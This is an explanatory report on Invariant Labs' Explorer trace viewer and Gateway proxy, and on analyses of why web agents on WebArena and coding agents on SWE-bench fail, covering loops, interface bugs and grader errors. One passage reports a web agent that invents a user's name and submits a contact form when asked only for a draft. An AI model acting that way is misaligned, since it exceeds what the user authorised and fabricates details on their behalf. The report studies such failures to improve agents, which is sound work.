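# Invariant Explorer and Invariant Labs' analyses of AI agent traces

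## Recording and reading an agent's run with Explorer

Invariant Explorer is an open-source program for viewing records of AI agents' work. Invariant Labs, a company in Zurich, released it in December 2024. The company also analyzed such records to study why agents fail at jobs like managing a web shop or fixing software bugs, and published its analyses.

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. The model only produces text, so to click a button or edit a file, it writes a tool call, which is a request that gives a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next step. Engineers call the prompt, the tools and the code that runs them the scaffold. A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool outputs in one agent run. Research papers often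 call a trace a "trajectory".

### What a trace contains

Invariant Labs' quickstart guide, *Getting Started With Explorer*, includes a trace with two entries. In the first, a user asks the agent to email their mother that they will be late for dinner. In the second, the assistant replies that it is sending the email and includes a tool call to `send_email` with two arguments, the address mom@mail.com and the subject line "Running late, sorry!"

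There the trace stops. It shows that the model requested an email, and leaves open whether one went out. The assistant's remark about sending it doesn't help, because the model wrote that remark in the same message as the request, before any tool could have run. What is missing is the tool output. Invariant Labs' *Traces*, the page of documentation that defines the parts of a trace, uses the same example and supplies the third entry: a message from the tool with the text "Email sent successfully." With that entry in place, a reader knows that the tool reported success. (Whether the email arrived is a further question, which no trace of this kind can settle.)

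The call's arguments include a recipient and a subject but no body, so the mother would learn that her child is running late but nothing about dinner. The omission hardly matters here, but in a longer run, a small gap between what the user asked for and what the call contained can be the bug.

Every entry in a trace has a role (user, assistant or tool) and some content. A trace usually opens with a user message, which may be the only one from the user, though users can also give feedback partway through. Assistant messages can include the model's reasoning as well as its replies. The trace format is compatible with the one OpenAI uses for chat and function calling, according to Invariant Labs' *Trace Format*, so a developer whose agent already stores its messages that way has little to convert.

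### Invariant Labs and Snyk

The company spun off from ETH Zurich in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Marc Fischer, a co-founder, was chief executive at the time of the sale. Invariant Labs' *About* page lists Luca Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer and two ETH computer science professors, Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr, as advisors. ETH's SRI Lab, in its list of former members, instead names another co-founder, Mislav Balunović, as chief technology officer. Neither page is dated, and the most likely explanation is that one replaced the other.

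Snyk, a software security company, announced on 24 June 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs for an undisclosed price. Snyk bought the company for its work on security, and the announcement (Snyk, 2025) focused on Invariant's research into attacks on agents and on Guardrails, its product for enforcing security rules. In the announcement, Fischer called agent-based systems "a powerful new class of software" that needs more oversight and stronger guarantees than older approaches provide. Snyk Labs (2025), Snyk's research arm, mentioned Explorer in a companion post as one of four products included in the deal.

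### The problem with raw logs

Agents' logs are usually in JSON, a text format of nested brackets and labelled fields that is easy for programs to read but hard for people. Lavinia Petrache and Luca Beurer-Kellner gave this as the reason for Explorer in Invariant Labs' announcement, *Releasing Explorer & Testing* (17 December 2024). They wrote that a developer looking for the cause of a failure has to work through thousands of lines, where extra metadata hides the few that matter.

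Petrache and Beurer-Kellner gave no figures for how long this takes. Bula, Pujar and colleagues (2025) at IBM give some in *SEAVIEW*, for which they interviewed 10 researchers and developers who had worked on software engineering agents. Eight had searched an experiment's output for runs that failed because of a faulty set-up, which they said took 15 minutes per experiment on average. Two recalled needing between half an hour and an hour when they were new to it. Six had written their own scripts for the purpose. The sample is small and the times are estimates from memory, but the answers support the claim that reading raw logs is slow enough to justify a tool. They don't show how much time any particular viewer saves, because nobody timed the participants with and without one.

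### Getting traces into Explorer

To use the hosted version of Explorer, a developer signs in with a GitHub account, generates an API key (a secret string that identifies the account) and uploads traces in one of two ways.

Invariant Labs recommends the first route, Gateway, which it added in March 2025. Gateway is a proxy between the agent and a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. To use it, the developer changes the web address to which the agent sends its model requests and adds the Invariant key. Gateway then forwards each request to the provider, returns the answer to the agent, and stores the exchange as a trace in Explorer.

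Almost nothing else has to change. In Invariant Labs' release post, *Invariant Gateway* (2025), Hemang Sarkar, Zishan Wei and Luca Beurer-Kellner pointed out that this suits security teams as well as developers. A team can record agents that other people built, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, without changing their code. Gateway also captures mouse clicks and screenshots from agents that operate a computer directly.

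Users have to trust Invariant, because everything the agent sends to the model passes through Invariant's servers. SWE-agent has no setting for a separate Invariant key, so under the instructions in Invariant Labs' *Invariant Gateway* package description, the user joins the Invariant key and the model provider's key into a single string. Gateway then splits the string and sends the provider its own part. So the user's paid credentials for OpenAI or Anthropic go through the proxy too.

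Gateway's position also limits what it can record. In an example in Invariant Labs' *Getting Started With Gateway*, an agent has a tool, `get_weather`, that returns "It's sunny." The tool runs on the developer's machine, so its output reaches Gateway only when the agent includes it in the next request to the model. If the agent crashes right after the tool runs, it never sends that request, and the trace ends at the tool call, as in the email example. Gateway has a separate mode for tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. In that mode, Gateway sits between the agent and the tool server, so it handles the tool traffic directly.

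The second route is a Python library, the Invariant SDK. The developer assembles the traces as lists of messages and pushes them to a named dataset, which Explorer creates or extends. This takes more work, and Invariant Labs' *SDK Installation* page lists no version for other programming languages. But the developer controls exactly what is uploaded, and can remove private details first or attach notes and scores to each trace. The SDK also suits runs that have already finished, since a proxy can only record what passes through it.

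Developers who don't want their traces on someone else's server can run Explorer themselves. One command downloads and starts it on a local machine through Docker, a system for packaging software, and Explorer keeps its data in a local folder. It accepts uploads from the SDK, as the hosted version does. But Invariant Labs' *Self-Host Explorer* guide recommends this version only for local use and directs teams that want to share one installation to the company's cloud.

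Gateway can also run locally, but by default it still sends its traces to the public Explorer site, though the release post presented local use as a way to keep sensitive data confidential. To keep the traces local, the user also has to run a local Explorer and change a setting so that Gateway points to it.

### Finding the trace that matters

Explorer groups traces into datasets, each a collection from one agent's runs on a set of related tasks. Invariant's example is a dataset of 500 traces from OpenHands, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SWE-bench. In this benchmark, agents fix real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the project's tests grade the result. OpenHands is the scaffold and Claude is the model. Changing either one produces a different agent, so it makes sense to keep the new agent's traces in a separate dataset.

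Reading 500 traces in full is impractical, so users rely on search. The basic search looks for an exact string and ignores case, so "maps" finds every trace containing that word. Invariant Labs' *Search* page also lists filters. `is:annotated` keeps traces that have notes, and `meta:tests_passed>3` keeps those whose metadata records more than three passed tests, if the uploader included that number. `is:invariant` groups traces by the type of error that Invariant's separate analyzer program detected.

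The reader goes through a trace step by step and can attach a note to an exact stretch of text. According to Invariant Labs' *Annotations* page, each note has an address, such as `messages.0.content:5-10`, which marks a range of characters in the first message. Both people and programs can write annotations, so a script that scans for errors can leave its findings where each error occurred. Developers can share the trace with colleagues or include it in a bug report on GitHub.

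The functions in the documentation help a person find the right place in a long record, but the reader still has to work out what went wrong there, except for errors the analyzer can detect. Petrache and Beurer-Kellner therefore overstated what Explorer does when they promised that developers could "pinpoint exactly where things went wrong". Text search is especially limited for finding the more interesting failures. For example, an agent that clicks the same dead link nine times leaves no distinctive word to search for. Explorer also works with Testing, a library for automated checks on agents that Invariant Labs released the same day.

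### The public registry

Along with the tool, Invariant Labs opened a public registry where anyone can read the traces of agents on well-known benchmarks. The first entries included SWE-bench, Cybench (a cybersecurity benchmark), and WebArena, where agents do tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop's administration pages and a map. Invariant Labs' *Benchmarks* page also mentions customer support and productivity automation.

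The registry may be the most useful part of the project for someone outside the field. A leaderboard gives only each agent's success rate, which is the share of tasks that the benchmark's grader counts as solved. The registry shows the runs behind that rate, so a reader can check how close the agent came on a task it failed, and whether it really solved a task that the grader counted as solved.

Invariant Labs chose a handful of agents per benchmark from those whose traces were already public, so the registry is a convenience sample and a poor basis for claims about agents in general. Submitters report their own scores. They enter the accuracy in the dataset's metadata, as in the documentation's example of a GPT-4o agent with 0.5 on WebArena, and then email the company to ask for a listing. Invariant Labs promises to review and verify each submission before listing it, but does not explain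 whether that means rerunning the benchmark's grader or only looking over the files.

### Other trace viewers

IBM researchers published two comparable tools in April 2025, four months after Explorer came out. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the one more similar to Explorer. It also turns raw records into something a person can navigate and annotate, but puts more emphasis on collecting human feedback about the agent's behaviour. SeaView, the tool from the interview study, starts with whole experiments. It separates runs in which the agent made a mistake from runs that failed for other reasons, such as a model timeout or a Docker container crash. It also compares experiments from before and after a change to the agent, and lists the tasks gained and lost. Bula and colleagues called SeaView the first of its kind without discussing Explorer, whose registry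 already let people compare agents on a benchmark. But Explorer's documentation describes no similar list of gains and losses, so SeaView would be more useful to a developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change helped. Explorer is better for working out why a particular run failed, since SeaView's developers say they still need to improve its side-by-side comparison of trajectories. Explorer was also open source from the start, while IBM's team planned to release SeaView's code only after the paper was accepted.

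### Is Explorer still maintained?

Explorer is probably not actively maintained. A copy of Invariant Labs' GitHub page from 3 November 2025 shows that Explorer's code was last updated on 20 October 2025 and Gateway's on 17 July 2025. There is no public sign of later work on Explorer, nor any notice that the hosted site has closed.

Snyk has put its effort into MCP-scan, Invariant's scanner for security holes in the tools that agents connect to, rather than Explorer. The scanner moved to Snyk's GitHub account under the name agent-scan, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its developers were still changing the code on 26 August 2026. In November 2025 the scanner had 1,235 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, while Explorer had 40.

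For new users in late 2026, running Explorer locally is a better choice than building on the hosted service, even though Invariant Labs recommended the hosted service for shared use. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and modify the code, so a team that depends on Explorer can maintain its own version if Snyk does not.

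## Finding and repairing failures in web-agent traces

Five months before Explorer came out, Mislav Balunović read hundreds of traces from the web agent SteP, looking for failures that a programmer could repair. SteP led the WebArena leaderboard at the time. Balunović published the results in Invariant Labs' *What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* on 10 July 2024.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 812 tasks. The paper's best agent, built on GPT-4, solved 14.41% of them, and SteP later reached 33.5%. Balunović studied SteP on two of the benchmark's websites, OpenStreetMap and ShoppingAdmin, the administration pages of a web shop. A typical OpenStreetMap task is to find the closest ice cream shop to a university, while a ShoppingAdmin task might be to raise a product's price by 10%.

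Agents have improved a great deal since then. On the leaderboard that the vendor Steel.dev had compiled by October 2026, WebTactix came first with 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks, and counting them as failures gives 73.2%. Another collection of results, Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena*, lists 75.7% for an agent called cotomi Act in an entry from May 2026. Both agents' scores are close to the 78.24% that five computer science students scored on a sample of 170 tasks for Zhou and colleagues. Researchers have since built harder benchmarks, such as *WebArena-Pro*, which has 300 tasks on 20 web applications. The best agent tested on it solved 37.0%. Balunović's analysis therefore records what went wrong in 2024, though its method for finding failures remains more useful than its scores.

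### The search box that kept filling up

Balunović started with loops, the most common complaint about agents, and selected every trace in which the agent repeated an action at least 15 times.

In one of these traces, the user asks for a bar around Carnegie Music Hall. The agent types "Carnegie Music Hall" into the map's search box and gets no results. It then types "bar near Carnegie Music Hall" about 20 times.

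The list of tool calls shows that the agent is stuck but not why, since each call looks sensible. The explanation is in the tool outputs. After every action, the agent received the page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its links, buttons and text boxes. Balunović compared the outlines from before and after each call (programmers call such a comparison a diff) and found this in the search box:

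`Carnegie Music Hbar near Cbar near Carnegie Music Hallarnegie Music Hallall`

The typing action did not clear the search box first, so it inserted each new query into the old one. Balunović described the new text as appended, but the diff shows it in the middle of the existing words. The map received a garbled query that grew longer with every retry. The intended query was good. Balunović noted elsewhere in the post that OpenStreetMap's search may understand "A near B" when it does not understand "A next to B".

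The repair made the typing action press Ctrl+A and Ctrl+Backspace before entering any text. An agent can still add to a query by typing the old and new text together.

Balunović concluded that the agent had no way to overwrite the text, but the agent may have been partly at fault. The actions Zhou and colleagues defined for WebArena include pressing a key combination, so an agent with access to that action could have cleared the box itself. The model also received the garbled query after every attempt, and its only visible response was to change "bar" to "bars". Still, repairing the interface made sense because one small change removed the problem from every task that involves retyping, whichever model the agent uses.

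### Dropdown menus that would not open

While reading traces with repeated actions, Balunović noticed that they often contained the word "combobox", the accessibility tree's label for a dropdown menu. A second filter therefore selected traces with at least 5 repeats of an action and the word "combobox" in the agent's messages.

In one of the results, the task was to show "Canon photo printer" listings by relevance. The agent searches for the printer, then repeatedly clicks the "Sort By" menu. The menu is listed as `expanded: False` in each recorded click, so as far as the agent can tell, it never opens.

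The filter would also pick up loops in search fields, because the shop's search field in the same trace has the label "combobox" too. That hardly matters in an exploratory search, where it means only a few extra traces to read.

The agent could not choose an option from a dropdown menu by clicking, because of a problem with the accessibility trees in Playwright, the software that controlled the browser. WebArena's original list of actions included no other way to do it. Balunović added an action, `select_option`, which bypasses the accessibility tree and finds the option in the page's HTML by its label. It can choose the wrong option if two menus on a page contain options with the same label, such as "yes" or "no", but Balunović found that it worked well in practice.

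IBM researchers later had trouble with the same two elements. In Marreed, Oved and colleagues (2025), *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, the planner in their agent, CUGA, often decided correctly to select from a dropdown or type into a search box. The part that carried out the actions then failed to find the right steps, often because websites build these elements differently. In response, IBM gave the agent immediate feedback on each interaction so that it could try another approach. This is more general than Balunović's solution, which needs a programmer to find each broken element and write an action for it.

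### How to count a loop

A filter for loops needs a rule for when two actions are the same, and the dropdown trace shows how easily the obvious rule goes wrong. The agent's first click on the menu has this description among its arguments:

`combobox 'Sort By' hasPopup: menu expanded: False`

From the second click on, the description is slightly different:

`combobox 'Sort By' focused: True hasPopup: menu expanded: False`

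The agent repeated the same click, but the first click had put the browser's focus on the menu, so a rule that compares all the arguments exactly treats that click as a different action. The rule would count five clicks as a run of four, and a filter for runs of at least five would miss the trace.

Comparing only the tool's name and the element's ID number solves this for clicks. For typing, this rule is too broad because it would flag an agent that sensibly tries five different queries in one search box. A better rule for typing ignores the element's description but still compares the typed text. Even then, the change from "bar" to "bars" would split the Carnegie Music Hall loop in two. Balunović did not state which rule the filters used. The choice makes little difference with a threshold of 15, but with a threshold of 5 it can affect whether the filters find a trace.

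Another option is to check whether the page changed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) examined 122 genuine failures from five benchmarks. In 36 of them, the agent kept repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. The paper proposes flagging repeated actions followed by an unchanged screen, which requires no calls to a model. Dong and colleagues had not tested this, and they warned that slow-loading pages would cause false alarms. Their detector would probably catch the dropdown loop, but it would miss the search box loop because the text grew with every attempt.

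Some loops don't consist of a single repeated action. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena and classified the 102 failures of their best one. Loops accounted for 44 of them. In 32 of those, the main problem was that the agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new. Another 7 came from repeating exactly the same action, 3 from repeated searches and 2 from going back and forth between pages. A filter that looks for one action many times in a row is designed to catch the 7 exact repeats and can easily miss the 32 scrolling loops.

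Language models can detect loops more flexibly. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent runs and marked, among other things, whether the agent had got stuck in a loop. On the WebArena runs, GPT-4o found 93.9% of the loops the experts had marked, and the experts had marked loops in 82.9% of the runs it flagged. For a few hundred traces, a crude filter and some reading are probably enough, especially as someone has to read the flagged traces anyway to find the cause.

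### Failures without a mechanical repair

Two other kinds of failure had no faulty action behind them, and for these Balunović could offer only changes to the prompt.

In one trace, the user wants to ask a shop owner for a student coupon through the shop's contact form. The agent has no name or email address for the user, so it invents both. It types "Your Name" into the name field and then "Alex Johnson", writes a polite message and submits the form, although the user asked only for a draft. If the typing action still had its original fault, the name field probably contained a mixture of the two names. Balunović used the trace to illustrate invented details and did not discuss the submission or the possible mixture of names. This is a good reason to read a whole trace even after finding one explanation for its failure.

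The other trace has a single tool call. The user asks for the three best-selling products in January 2023, and the agent immediately answers with the current best-sellers on the front page, which are from 2024.

Balunović addressed the invented details by adding a prompt instruction to use information from the website rather than from memory, and the ignored date by adding one never to answer from the front page alone when a question involves a specific period. Balunović acknowledged that the first change was incomplete and that the second problem lay in the model's ability to follow instructions.

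Two years later, in the audit by Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed the January question when the scaffold gave it only a structured memory of its progress. It succeeded when the prompt also explained where to find the bestseller report and which dates to enter. That is much more help than Balunović's instruction gave, which was not to trust the front page, with no indication of where else to look.

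Adding such guidance also made the agent fail some tasks. Across the 165 tasks, with a limit of 25 actions, the agent solved 20 that it had failed without the guidance and failed 14 that it had solved. In one of the new failures, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran it. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so some of these changes are surely chance, and the net gain of six tasks was not statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that prompt repairs in general can harm some tasks, and looking only at the trace that led to a repair will not reveal which ones.

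### Does WebArena's grader reject correct answers?

Balunović blamed some of the remaining failures on the benchmark. In one task, the agent has to write a product review, and the grader rejects any review that doesn't contain the words "I am a loyal customer", even if it says the same thing differently.

WebArena checks text in three ways. An `exact_match` check requires the whole answer to be identical to the reference, `must_include` allows other text around a required phrase, and `fuzzy_match` uses a language model to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. The review task behaves like a `must_include` check, which is more common than `exact_match`. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper about another web agent, counted 176 `must_include` tasks and 45 `exact_match` tasks.

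AgentRewardBench is a good test of the complaint because its experts judged the same runs as the automatic graders. On WebArena, the grader accepted only 53.8% of the runs that the experts considered successful. When asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine, one agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The grader rejected this answer because it required the park's name alone.

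So Balunović was right, and the problem was larger than the post suggested. The grader also made the opposite mistake of accepting failed runs, which Balunović did not mention. The experts judged 21% of the runs it accepted to be failures. This can easily happen when a grader searches for a phrase, since a wrong answer can contain the right words.

The effect varied widely between models, as the success rates from Lù and colleagues show:

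| Model behind the agent | WebArena's grader | Experts | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 55.1% | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 33.3% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 22.4% | 4.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL beat GPT-4o by the grader's count but clearly lost by the experts' count. Disagreement among the experts is unlikely to explain this, since a second expert who reviewed GPT-4o's runs agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

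The exact figures may not hold for the whole benchmark. Lù and colleagues used 100 WebArena tasks and took up to eight for each combination of website and checking method, which gives rare combinations too much weight. Gan and colleagues found a smaller gap on their subset, where correcting wrongly rejected runs raised success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 points, but they reviewed only failures and so could not find wrongly accepted runs. Dong and colleagues judged 5 of 23 rejected WebArena runs to be successes, but they drew their sample from AgentRewardBench, so their evidence partly overlaps with that of Lù and colleagues.

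Some faults are in the tasks rather than the string checks. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks and found annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, in 75 and evaluation problems in another 59. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks and replaced the phrase search with more tolerant comparisons, which reduced wrongful rejections by about 11% for the agent it tested. *Surfer 2* replaced string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. These repairs make individual scores more believable, but two WebArena scores may now come from different graders, so a small lead on a leaderboard may not show that one agent is better.

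### What produced the higher scores?

With all the changes in place, SteP's success rate rose from 30% to 46% on OpenStreetMap and from 24% to 31% on ShoppingAdmin. The post advertised "up to 16% improvements", but the gains were 16 and 7 percentage points. In relative terms, the agent solved about 53% more tasks on OpenStreetMap and 29% more on ShoppingAdmin.

It is impossible to tell how much of this came from the repairs, because Balunović also switched the model from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed better according to the post. Separating the two effects would have required running the repaired scaffold with GPT-4o and the old scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The post doesn't report either run, or any test of the repairs one at a time.

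The grader makes the comparison even harder because it underrates some models far more than others. Changing the model can therefore change the score even if the agent completes the same number of tasks. The direction of this effect is unknown here because AgentRewardBench did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Balunović nevertheless compared the gain from "these simple fixes" with the gain from the SteP algorithm, which had raised the success rate from roughly 20% to 30% compared with a simple agent. The numbers don't support that comparison. The post also does not report how often each failure occurred, which would at least have shown an upper limit on what each repair could contribute. For example, if the typing fault had made 3 of every 100 map tasks fail, repairing it could have added at most three percentage points to the success rate on those tasks.

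The diffs are better evidence for the two interface repairs than the scores are. They show the search box filling with garbled text, and there is no reason to doubt that clearing it first stops this. The diffs don't provide similar evidence for the prompt changes. Balunović described no held-out tasks, meaning tasks set aside while looking for failures and used only to measure the result. An instruction about front pages and dates could therefore have raised the score on the questions that inspired it without improving the agent elsewhere. A fair test would hold back whole templates rather than random tasks, because Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's 812 tasks from 241 templates, and many tasks differ only in a name or a date.

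IBM's team came closer to this with CUGA. After each round of repairs, Marreed and colleagues first reran the agent on the tasks where they had found the failures, then on a larger sample, going from 22 tasks to 44, 90, 190 and finally all 812. Success sometimes dropped slightly on the larger sample, a sign that the smaller one had not captured all the difficulties. The final success rate of 61.7% includes tasks the team had used during development, so it is not a clean held-out result either. But at every stage the team could see whether the improvements extended beyond the traces it had already studied. Even with their own dashboard and trace viewer, Marreed and colleagues found that tracing failures to their causes and classifying them took a lot of manual work.

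## What traces show about coding agents on SWE-bench

Loops and faulty tool calls spoiled some of the web-agent runs that Balunović read, and they may also cause coding agents to fail. Invariant Labs' available pages document a collection of SWE-bench traces but give no failure counts. Studies by other researchers, ranging from 120 runs to more than 400,000, found both problems more often in failed runs than in successful ones. But hard tasks make runs both longer and more likely to fail, which can make loops and errors look more harmful than they are.

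### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the repair, and it submits a patch, a set of changes to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which the software vendor Klu (2026) describes in a glossary. The fail-to-pass tests are the ones that the human developer added or changed when resolving the issue. They fail on the old code, and the agent never sees them. The pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

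An agent can fail by never finding the faulty code, by fixing the bug but breaking something else, or by submitting nothing. *Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025) classifies 1,832 failures by eight leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. In 64 cases, the agent produced no patch. In 183, the patched code ran but gave wrong results. In 1,521, or 83%, the test log contained a parsing or runtime error, such as Python's `TypeError`.

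That large group is less informative than it looks because it combines different failures. If the original issue was that a function raises a `TypeError`, the group includes agents that didn't fix the bug as well as agents whose own patches crash.

Bugs in the grader caused some of the failures. Chen and colleagues read the logs of 56 failed runs that showed no recognisable error message and found that 10 had passed every test. On one task, `astropy-7606`, the grader marked all eight agents as failing even though they passed every test. On two others, the tests broke during preparation whatever the agent had submitted. SWE-bench's maintainers confirmed all three bugs. They account for only 24 of the 1,832 failures, so they hardly affect the overall results, but looking for the agent's mistake in one of those 24 traces would be wasted effort.

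A score also doesn't separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the scaffold. Chen and colleagues point to three agents that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved 62.2%, 46.2% and 33.6% of the tasks.

### Scrolling and editing in circles

*Invariant Agent Stack*, Invariant Labs' description of its Python package, mentions that some coding agents get stuck in loops, either scrolling through long files or repeatedly failing to edit the same file. Invariant Labs credits both observations to the developers of SWE-agent, who found them by hand. Invariant Labs contributed a way to search for such patterns with its analyzer program. The example filter selects traces in which one `scroll_down` call leads to a second and then a third. It also selects traces in which an agent sensibly reads a long file from top to bottom.

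*What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal* includes a clear case of the editing loop. SWE-agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked for 56 steps on an issue in the web framework Django. Almost every step was an edit, and the run produced 54 errors before it failed. Separating looping from tool-use errors as the cause would be artificial, since the agent was repeating an action that kept going wrong.

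In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) measured how common repetition is. They labelled by hand every pair of consecutive actions in 40 runs from each of three agents, about 10 of them successful. They counted a repetition when the agent took the same action again to no new effect, such as rerunning a test without changing the code. The table gives repetitions as a share of all consecutive pairs.

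| Agent | Benchmark | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | Defects4J (Java bugs) | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | SWE-bench Lite | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | SWE-bench Lite | 0% | 7.3% |

All three agents repeated themselves more when they failed. OpenHands rarely did so even in failed runs, at about one pair of actions in 77. RepairAgent repeated itself most, but it ran on the old GPT-3.5 model and on a different benchmark. AutoCodeRover's runs averaged only six steps, so its 0% repetition rate is based on roughly 50 pairs.

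Bouzenia and Pradel also looked at sequences of four actions and found that failed OpenHands runs contained more cycles of searching and exploring, or of testing and fixing. They do not claim that any of these patterns caused the failures.

### Most runs survive a few errors

If errors derail coding agents, runs with errors should fail more often. Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,977 runs by the same eight agents, using a program that picked Python error messages out of the tool outputs. Runs with at least one error succeeded 54.61% of the time and runs without any succeeded 54.42% of the time, which is practically the same. The number of errors mattered much more:

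| Errors during the run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| 1–2 | 58.6% |
| 3–5 | 54.9% |
| 6–10 | 52.1% |
| 11–15 | 37.2% |
| 16–20 | 28.0% |
| More than 20 | 22.6% |

A few errors are normal when fixing software. A careful agent often starts by writing a script that reproduces the bug, and the script is supposed to fail. The extraction rule collects any error message, including those an agent causes on purpose, which may be why runs with one or two errors did slightly better than runs with none. These figures are therefore only a rough measure of tool-use errors, because a call that runs a script can work as intended and still return a Python error.

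Agents also recovered from most kinds of error. The most common was `ModuleNotFoundError`, which means Python cannot find a piece of software the code needs. It appeared 1,053 times, but only 14% of the distinct cases recurred within the same run. Database integrity errors in Django were much rarer but more likely to recur, with 15 of 26 doing so. In the worst case, a `TypeError` recurred 106 times in one run.

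The errors in an agent's trace were seldom the ones that made its patch fail. Chen and colleagues found only 51 matches between errors that agents encountered while working and errors in the final tests. They conclude that agents misjudge their own patches and stop too early. Someone debugging an agent will therefore often not find the decisive error in the trace, because it first occurs when the grader runs tests that the agent never saw.

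Bouzenia and Pradel measured how often an agent's action does not match the plan it has just stated, which is closer to a tool-use error. In one run, RepairAgent had a correct patch by its sixth step. Its stated plan was to refine the patch, but it submitted an empty one, lost track of whether the bug was still there, and continued until step 38. Such mismatches occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and 1 of its 10 successful ones. Part of that gap comes from run length, since failed runs averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22. For OpenHands, the share of steps with a mismatch was 3.5% in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones.

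Some of these errors can be fixed mechanically, much like the web agent's problem with the search box. SWE-agent's scaffold checks each edit and blocks those with syntax errors. Chen and colleagues report that this raised its success rate by 3%, a useful gain that still leaves most failures unfixed.

### Comparing runs on the same task

Confounding by task difficulty could explain the fall from 58.6% to 22.6% in Chen and colleagues' figures. A hard task could cause both the errors and the failure, so the same pattern could appear even if errors don't accumulate and ruin a run.

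Suppose an agent attempts an easy task 100 times and a hard task 100 times. The easy task takes about 10 commands, and the agent solves it 90 times. The hard task takes about 50 commands, and the agent solves it 10 times. Suppose also that within each task, run length is unrelated to success, so a failed run is longer than a successful one exactly half the time.

If we draw one failed run and one successful run at random from the whole collection, 81% of the time the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful run from the easy one, so the failed run has more commands. Another 18% of the time, both runs come from the same task, and the failed run has more commands in half of those pairs. The failed run therefore has more commands in 90% of all pairs. A researcher who saw only that figure might decide to stop agents that run too many commands, but that would only mean giving up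 on the hard task.

*Four Takeaways from 413K Agent Traces* reports the same effect in real runs. It analyzes a public collection of 413,278 runs on software tasks similar to SWE-bench's but not taken from it. Most of its results come from a subset of 77,169 runs, in which 3,381 tasks had both failed and successful attempts. When failed and successful runs were paired across tasks, the failed run had more commands in 70% of pairs. The figure fell to 53% when both runs attempted the same task; 50% would mean no relationship.

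Repeated commands were a more reliable sign of failure, though the association was modest. In 6,510 pairs of runs on the same task, one run succeeded and the other failed, and only one had repeated exactly the same command in its first 30%. The run with the repeat was the one that failed in 59.6% of these pairs. In the other 40.4% it succeeded, so a rule that stopped every agent at its first repeat would have lost those successes.

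Their definition also covers more than looping. It includes an agent that runs a test, edits the code and runs the test again, even though that agent has done nothing wrong. Bouzenia and Pradel excluded such cases by counting only repeats that had no new effect. Applying the same rule to the larger collection might well show a stronger association between looping and failure.

Editing many files early was a better warning sign of failure than repetition. When a failed and a successful run on the same task differed in whether they had edited three or more files in their first 30%, the run that had done so was the failed one 63.7% of the time. Editing that many files early suggests that the agent has not worked out where the bug is.

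Chen and colleagues had eight agents' runs on the same 500 tasks, so they could have made a similar comparison, but they reported none. Without it, their figures cannot separate the harm done by errors from the difficulty of the tasks. The same problem affects a measure in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, the share of different words in an agent's reasoning. This share falls in almost any text as it gets longer, because common words recur, so a long run on a hard task would score low even if the agent never repeated itself. Runs in the lowest quarter on this measure succeeded 10.7% of the time and those in the third quarter 33.1%, but that difference does not by itself show that agents repeat themselves before they fail.

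### What reading only failed traces misses

If 20 of 50 failed traces contain a loop, loops are common in failures, but they may be nearly as common in successes, and you can't tell by reading only failed traces. A better method is to compare each failed run with a successful run by the same agent on the same task and look for where they diverge.

*Four Takeaways from 413K Agent Traces* compares two runs on the same issue in a project called sepal_ui, only one of which succeeded. Both agents began by planning, looking at the project folder and opening its README file. The successful agent then located the tests and ran the one that was failing. The other agent opened the test file but ran no tests early on. It searched the code three times in a row and later spread its edits over several files.

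This explains one failure well, but it is a poor basis for a general rule that agents should test first, because most failing agents already do. In the same collection, agents ran a test before their first edit in 86.3% of failed runs and 91.4% of successful runs.

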